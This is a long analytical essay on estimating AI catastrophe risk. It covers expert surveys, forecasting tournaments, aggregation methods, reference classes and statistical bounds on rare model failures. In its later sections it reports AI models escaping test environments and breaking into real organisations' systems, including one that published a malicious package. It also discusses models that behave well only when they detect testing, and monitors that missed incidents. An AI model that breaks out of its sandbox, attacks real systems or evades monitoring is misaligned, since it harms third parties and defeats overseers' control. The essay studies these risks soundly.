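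Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was not clearly related to their views on long-term risk. The errors about AI progress are a reason to discount forecasts that relied on advanced AI being far away, but they are little evidence about whether such AI would kill people once it existed.

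### How a panel reached 17% by 2030

The Delphi panel's 17% by 2030 is compatible with a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 because the panel was judging a far smaller disaster. Its threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to privacy, democracy or other goods, so a financial disaster could meet it without killing anyone. In the tournament, a "catastrophe" had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The AI experts there gave that a 0.35% chance by 2030.

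The panel's lower figure of 9% assumes that companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps against AI risks. Saeri and colleagues did not specify those steps, so participants may have imagined quite different policies.

The format may also have raised the estimates. Participants distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and some may have put a few points on the last level rather than leave it empty. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if no new safeguards were added. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks probably overlap. Even so, the combined results are hard to accept unless the risks overlap a great deal or some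 of the individual estimates are too high.

### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the broadest question from the survey of researchers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The mean answer was 10.2% and the median 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. The question covered any AI cause, but 88% of the models' answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely one.

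The models' close agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be. Developers train language models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and then shape the models' answers by similar methods. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Kauk therefore thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

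A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n judgements have errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match). The average of all n is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With 241 models and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 241 / 121, or about 2. Adding another thousand models of the same kind would leave it at about 2. The models' narrow spread doesn't reveal the size of the error they share.

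Models that cost more, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. They may reason better about the risk, or they may have been trained on different text. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes, which would be a much better test than polling more models.

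The formula also applies to people. A group of experts who have read the same few essays, or of superforecasters who often talk to each other, counts as fewer independent opinions than the group has members.

### Choosing how to combine the answers

Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. Different reasonable ways of combining these into one number give very different results.

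The mean is (0.1% + 1% + 30%) / 3, or about 10.4%. It is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the three people is correct but has no idea which. The median is the middle value, 1%, and would still be 1% if the highest estimate were 90%. Because it depends on the order of the answers and not on how extreme they are, it protects against careless or strategic responses.

The third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root gives their geometric mean:

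(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.428571)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0163

The pooled odds convert to a probability of about 1.6%. The method assumes that all three people are trying to interpret the same evidence, and that each is as likely to overestimate the odds by a given factor as to underestimate them by that factor. If all three learn something that multiplies their odds by five, the pooled odds also rise fivefold, which is not generally true of the mean.

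The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the lowest of the three changes from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the pooled figure falls from 1.6% to 0.16%, while the arithmetic mean barely moves. A single estimate of zero would bring the pooled figure to zero. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to high estimates. If the highest doubles to 60%, the arithmetic mean nearly doubles to 20.4%, while the pooled figure rises only to 2.4%.

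For an event that would kill 8 billion people, the mean implies about 830 million expected deaths, the pooled odds about 130 million and the median 80 million. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude, because a few high values dominate the mean. This objection is fair if the high values are mistakes, but much weaker if they come from a view of AI that might be right.

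The best way to combine forecasts depends on why they differ. When people see the same evidence and differ through random error, the median or the pooled odds will usually work better than the mean. In the tournament, the median short-range forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But the disagreement about AI catastrophe seems different. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a survey of AI experts by Field that found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they cannot. If only one camp is right and nobody knows which, the mean is the better guide to expected harm. Anyone who publishes a combined figure should at least name the rule they used, since in the survey of AI researchers the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

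### Why small probabilities are hard to elicit

People tend to answer in round numbers. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest figure that comes to mind. If their considered view would have been 0.01%, the answer overstates expected harm a hundredfold. Someone else with the same view may write 0%, which implies that no precaution against extinction is worth taking.

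The format of the question can matter even more. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. The examples may have helped them think about small numbers, or may only have hinted that the researchers wanted a small number. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but the format affects their answers too. When asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, they gave answers that averaged 17 years away. When asked instead for the probability that this would happen by certain years, they gave answers that implied 34 years.

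People who forecast extinction can't learn from their mistakes the way weather forecasters do, by finding out the next day whether it rained. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that there are few good substitutes for the long-run outcome. Suppose one person gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this year and another gives 1%. A year without catastrophe is 99.9% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second, so seeing one barely helps us decide between them.

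The results also depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a public event at Harvard University, where the audience's median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, but the question also differed slightly from the one the researchers answered and was asked more than two years later. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, put AI's contribution to the risk of near-extinction by 2100 at about 3 percentage points.

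Expert samples have the same problem. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, although the invitation was vague about the subject and checks found no large bias. The Delphi panel included people who had nominated themselves. Choosing experts for their knowledge of AI risk does not solve this. Researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates, but this could be because the arguments are good or because worried people spend more time on them. Choosing experts only for their skill in machine learning is no better. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled people in the field had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety.

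### Comparing AI with past events

Good forecasters often start with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past events (the reference class), and then adjust it for the case at hand. Nobody has yet seen what superhuman AGI does, so the difficulty is choosing a reference class for it.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several candidates and calculated a rate for each over 50 years. The classes with figures for extinction or serious failure include the following:

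| Reference class | What the figure measures | Weighted average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | 0.61% to 6.33% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
| Present AI systems | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0 to 0.10% |
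| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |

The average for the first class is more than 1,200 times the average for the last. People who fear AI often compare it to the arrival of humans, which was followed by the extinction of many large animals. The comparison captures the idea that greater intelligence brings power over others, but animals did not design humans or test them before release. Asteroid figures, by contrast, may well be too low for AI, because an asteroid has no aims and does not adapt when people try to stop it.

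The choice of class is only the first of several choices. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple frequency would be zero. To avoid this, Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical starting point that amounts to having already seen half an extinction and half a safe outcome. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next is then

0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven safe inventions give a risk estimate of about 6%, and 81 give about 0.6%. An analyst using the same history will therefore get a much higher estimate by counting broad categories of invention than by counting each invention separately. Freitas-Groff did both, and the results span about the same range. The starting point also matters, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges, because the data contain no extinctions to outweigh it.

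Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the reference classes. Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side puts forward its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. This makes it modestly useful. For example, someone who puts the chance at one in a million should be able to explain why AI is more like an asteroid than like a new intelligent species.

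### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: with past frequencies, as an insurer does for car accidents; with a well-tested theory, as physicists can for some natural events; or with personal judgement. They say only judgement is available for extinction from AI, which has no suitable reference class and no such theory. Expressing that judgement as a number makes it look more rigorous than it is, which they call "pseudo-quantification". Forecasters also cannot establish a track record on events this rare.

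Evidence from surveys and tournaments largely supports their premises. Estimates vary with the wording of the question, the format, the sample and the rule for combining answers, and accuracy on short-range questions has not shown whose long-range views deserve more trust.

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a government rejects a $10 billion measure that would halve the risk of human extinction from AI, and values that harm at $550 trillion, the top of Stix and colleagues' damage scale. If it decides by expected harm, it is acting as though the risk is below about 1 in 27,500, the level at which halving the risk would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. A government that refuses to state a probability still makes this judgement, but makes it harder for anyone to challenge. Unreliable estimates also don't justify assuming that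 the risk is low.

The reply doesn't make the estimates more accurate. It also assumes that only cost and expected harm matter, but a government might reject a measure because it restricts people's freedom for reasons that many of them reasonably dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that every policy is a bet and still object to using a survey median to justify a restrictive one. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

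How much the unreliability matters depends on the cost of the measure. For the $10 billion measure, even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 100 times the break-even probability, so their dispute with the experts doesn't affect the decision. If the measure cost $10 trillion, the break-even probability would be about 3.6%. The AI experts' median in the tournament is just below that and the AI researchers' median in the survey is just above it, and neither is reliable enough to show whether the measure would be worth its cost. The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned similarly about small sums. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share.

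## Measuring rare failures in tests and in use

Although nobody can count AI catastrophes, developers can count smaller failures, such as a model deleting files against instructions or breaking into a computer outside its task, by checking the records of many runs in tests or ordinary use. If a failure is common, the share of runs in which it occurs is a good estimate of its rate. The rate is harder to estimate for a failure that has never appeared, because a record with no failures is consistent with a rate of zero and with many rates above zero.

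### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. For 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

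p ≈ 3 / n

If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. A single failure in the 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

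The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. This is different from a 95% chance that the model's rate is below 0.03%, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before testing.

Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and even that rate may be too high for a popular product. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

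### When monitors miss failures

The rule of three assumes that someone notices every failure. If a monitor catches only a share d of them, the test limits the rate of detected failures, which is d × p. The bound on the true rate is then

p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. For 10,000 trials with no detected failures, the bound rises to 0.06%, or 60,000 failures in 100 million uses. If the monitor catches one failure in a hundred, the bound is 3%, or 3 million failures.

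A developer can estimate d by planting known failures in the records and counting how many the monitor finds. If it finds all 20 planted failures, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 14%, because a monitor that catches only 86% of such failures has a 5% chance of finding all 20. Real failures may also be harder to recognise than planted ones.

In 2026, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic checked whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have caught three of these incidents. They would have caught two, but missed the one that worried the company most. Anthropic reports that the model's reasoning in that incident led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed.

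The value of d can therefore differ between kinds of failure. A model with covert capabilities, meaning it can deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence, could bring d close to zero for the most dangerous failures. No number of clean trials would then give a useful bound.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting passes and failures doesn't show how close each test came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on the first attempt and give a harmful answer on the thousandth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests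 produced at least one harmful answer.

The chance that a particular query produces the behaviour in question is its elicitation probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by sampling many answers or, more cheaply, by calculating how likely the model is to give one specific harmful answer.
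2. Keep the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as the top 1 in 100,000 for 100,000 queries, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

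Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the highest is 1 in 100, or 10⁻². Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% halves the exponent, from −4 to −2. If the line continues, the exponent halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then elicit the failure about 10% of the time (10⁻¹), and the worst of 100,000 about 32% of the time (10⁻⁰·⁵). Yet a developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no failures.

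Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a wide range of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

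The forecasts extended to deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and the queries in both came from the same source. With only ten points to fit, a few unusual queries can also change the slope of the line. More fundamentally, the method depends on near misses. If a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger, and no test query comes close to it, the ten highest values won't reveal the risk.

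### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, is working on methods that might detect a dangerous AI system without an example of it failing. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a system that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects it is in training. Testers might never find an input that makes it misbehave. But the system would probably misjudge its situation occasionally, so its chance of catastrophic behaviour would be higher than a harmless system's, even if both chances were too small to observe. An estimate accurate enough to show this difference could identify the dangerous system.

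Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods for ARC on a much simpler problem. They asked how often a random input would make each of three very small language models choose a particular word or word fragment next. To learn the true rates, they ran each model more than 4 billion times on each type of input. They then picked outputs with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of those outputs even once.

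One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the alteration. A failing input that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

The other approach used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The better of two versions worked as follows:

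1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before it chooses an output.
2. Split each record into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target output and one containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns n real records into n² artificial ones.
4. Calculate the share of artificial records that would produce the target output.

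With 65,536 runs, the third step gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate very low rates. Both approaches outperformed ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton still think using activations is promising, because importance sampling has to find inputs that fail. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that leads to a given output would be practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate if the outputs are treated as random.

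Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and outputs again. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no failing input and so estimated zero, while recombining activations tended to overestimate. Their method breaks the rare event into easier stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target, makes variations of them, raises the threshold and repeats, then multiplies the shares that pass each stage. Six stages with a 10% pass rate each would give an estimate of one in a million. This method was generally the most accurate when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations did better because it erred on the high side, a bias that someone assessing a catastrophe may well prefer.

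ARC has since shown that an estimate can be made without samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer of the network changes it. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. However, these were simple networks with random weights, and adapting the method to trained networks, the kind people use, remains an open problem.

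Importance sampling has come closer to practical use. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make it more willing to cause harm, sampled its answers and corrected for the change. They could estimate harmful-answer rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) altered the model's weights instead and estimated events as rare as one in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause it partway through its answers, copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and weight each copy so that the estimate is still right on average.

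All of these methods need an automatic rule for deciding which outputs count as failures. Such a rule is easy to write when the failure is a single word, but much harder when it is a catastrophe. ARC's proposal assumes a "catastrophe detector" that ARC does not yet know how to build, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that their automated judge would miss. None of this work has estimated how often a leading model would take a catastrophic action.

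### Anthropic's transcript scans

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

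The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

The first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. By September, Anthropic had reported that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

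Any failure rate calculated from these counts depends almost entirely on the denominator. The table also includes results from a later experiment in which Anthropic simulated a similar situation, with a task whose only solution was out of bounds.

| Situation | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs in the first scan | 6 runs with break-ins out of 141,006 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts in the wider scan | 7 runs with break-ins out of about 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |
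| Rebuilt exercise, Claude Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action | About 80% |
| Rebuilt exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Severely harmful action | About 30% |

The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first, mainly because the wider scan added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Neither rate measures how often a model attacks real systems when it has the chance. Calculating that would require the number of runs in which the model had an open connection, a task it could not solve by permitted means and a vulnerable target within reach. Anthropic has not published that number. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions the company had not fully answered, including which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered.

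Applying the rule of three to the wider scan would also be a mistake. Finding no further incidents in 481 million transcripts would give a bound of about 1 in 160 million only if the scan caught every incident. The scan did find all four known incidents, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like. By the same reasoning as for planted failures, a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would also find all four 5% of the time.

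Even so, the wider scan is evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour of this kind. If one transcript in a million had contained another such attack, there would have been about 481 of them. Even if the scan caught only 1% of attacks, it would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, provided the attacks were independent and left the signs that the first pass looked for. The scan provides much less evidence about harm that needs no internet access, such as a model corrupting training data.

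### Why the bounds may not carry over to catastrophe

Developers cite clean tests as evidence when they rate catastrophic risk as low. The rule of three's upper bound on failures holds in use only if the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive there. Suppose a model fails half the time in one unusual situation, which makes up 1 in a million test inputs but 1 in 1,000 real uses. A test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of never including the situation. In 100 million uses, the situation would come up 100,000 times and cause 50,000 failures, compared with the upper bound of 30,000 from the rule of three.

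Inputs that seem similar can have very different failure rates. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer to one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender about 5 times in a trillion, but 1.5 times in 1,000 for a reworded version with much the same meaning. In Anthropic's case, the tests lacked a whole type of situation. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and its checks before release found no sign of such serious misbehaviour.

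#### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Suppose a model recognises a share a of tests and always behaves well in them, but otherwise behaves as it would in use. Only the unrecognised tests provide information, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If the model recognises 99% of tests, only 100 of 10,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%, or up to 3 million failures in 100 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no bound. More tests of the same kind would not help then, and a developer would do better to make the tests more realistic.

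Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in tests than in use. In Anthropic's rebuilt exercises, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. If they would have stopped on a real system, the 30% rate overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation while attacking real systems.

Anthropic tested whether that belief was driving Mythos 5's behaviour by restarting the model from points in the original run and changing the evidence about whether its environment was real. Stronger evidence that it was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

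Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents, responded to different evidence. In reruns, it took some action against the company's site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Experiments like these show how much a model's behaviour depends on the information it has about its situation, which a count of failures doesn't measure.

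#### Repeated trials and rare opportunities

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents were repeats of a single exercise, and in all four the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target. Suppose a test of 10,000 trials consists of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If the scenario determines whether the model fails, the test has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is again 3%.

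Failures in use may also be linked. Copies of one model share weights, so a trigger that affects one copy can affect all of them at once. Thirty failures in the same hour might overwhelm responders who might be able to handle thirty spread over a year.

Most uses of a model give it no chance to cause a catastrophe. A model asked to correct a paragraph, for example, has no opportunity to corrupt the training of a future model. Suppose that 100 million uses include ten real opportunities for catastrophic sabotage, and that the model would take each one with a probability of 10%. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But the average rate is one attempt per 100 million uses, which is far too low for an ordinary test to detect.

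A developer therefore learns more by testing the dangerous opportunities directly. Thirty clean trials of such an opportunity give an upper bound of about 10% per opportunity, which still allows a 65% chance of at least one attempt over ten opportunities. Lowering that 65% bound to 1% would take about 3,000 clean trials. The trials would have to be independent of each other and realistic enough that the model could not distinguish them from real opportunities.

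## Allowing for error in the estimate

Bounds from tests depend on assumptions, such as that trials are independent and that someone would notice a failure. An estimate of catastrophic risk depends on many more. Anyone who publishes such an estimate has to decide how much to allow for the chance that some of its assumptions are wrong.

### Chance, ignorance and model error

Suppose a model attempts sabotage once in every 100 million uses on average, and people use it 100 million times a year. Even a developer who knew this rate exactly could not predict the number of attempts in a given year. The model would make no attempts in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty.

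In practice the developer does not know the rate, which might be 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion. More data can reduce this uncertainty about an input. The developer's model of the situation may also be wrong. If one trigger can set off every copy of the AI system at once, the attempts are not independent, and the calculation above does not apply even if the developer knows the average rate precisely. Analysts call both problems epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

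Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains that statistics handle chance variation well but generally not ignorance, whereas a probability that expresses a degree of belief can cover both. For AI, ignorance is the larger problem. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give three reasons for this ignorance: historical data is lacking, outsiders have limited access to the systems, and even developers have no blueprint of how a neural network works.

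### When the argument itself may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is one in a thousand. Then

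P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. If the developer refined the calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. Finding and fixing flaws would reduce the total far more. The table shows how the total changes with the two uncertain inputs when the argument gives one in a million.

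| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 in a million | 2 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 1% | 2 in a million | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 10% | 11 in a million | 101 in a million | 1,001 in a million |

The possibility of argument failure matters most when the estimate is tiny. If an argument puts the risk at 10%, a 1% chance of a flaw hardly changes it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an example of a much smaller estimate. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure that an argument contains no mistake.

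Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a mistake could as easily make an estimate too high as too low, but an estimate close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. By the same reasoning, an argument that catastrophe is almost certain should leave a reader somewhat less certain than that.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the risks cancel out. This reply doesn't apply to advanced AI, because researchers have described specific ways it could cause a catastrophe.

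### How likely a flaw is

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular argument is flawed, but error rates in similar work give a rough idea. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Hospitals make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though such errors can be fatal.

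They also suggest splitting an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and judging each separately. A theory or model does not have to be exactly true, only adequate for the purpose. An argument about AI might divide as follows:

- Theory: a model's written reasoning reveals its plans well enough for a monitor to catch sabotage.
- Model: the analyst's list of pathways includes all the important ones.
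- Calculations: the software that scanned the records did what its designers intended.

If these three are 98%, 95% and 99% likely, each assuming the ones before it, the probability that the argument is sound is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance of a flaw, even though each doubt seemed small. Mistakes in the last category have already happened. For example, Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

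High stakes and expert staff do not prevent such errors. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and those reactions supplied most of the energy.

The safety case for a particle collider in New York had a subtler flaw, which the experts missed. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider started up, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

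A developer can lower the chance of a flaw in its risk estimate by having outsiders repeat the work. If independent reviewers would find 90% of serious flaws and they find none, a 1% chance of a flaw falls to about 0.1%. Adding a second argument also helps. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But with AI, one cause could defeat both. For example, an argument from clean tests and an argument from clean monitoring records would both fail if the model could recognise tests and hide its actions.

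### The risk that remains if the argument fails

The other input, the risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the estimate one would have made without the argument. The online essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery. If Bob holds one of a million tickets and the draw turns out to be fixed, his chance of winning is still about one in a million, because there is no reason to think anyone fixed it in his favour. A flaw in an argument therefore doesn't always justify a much higher estimate.

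For AI, even the starting point is disputed. Freitas-Groff's comparisons with past events put the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The risk from one current model over a few months should be lower than the risk from all future systems over decades, but nobody knows by how much.

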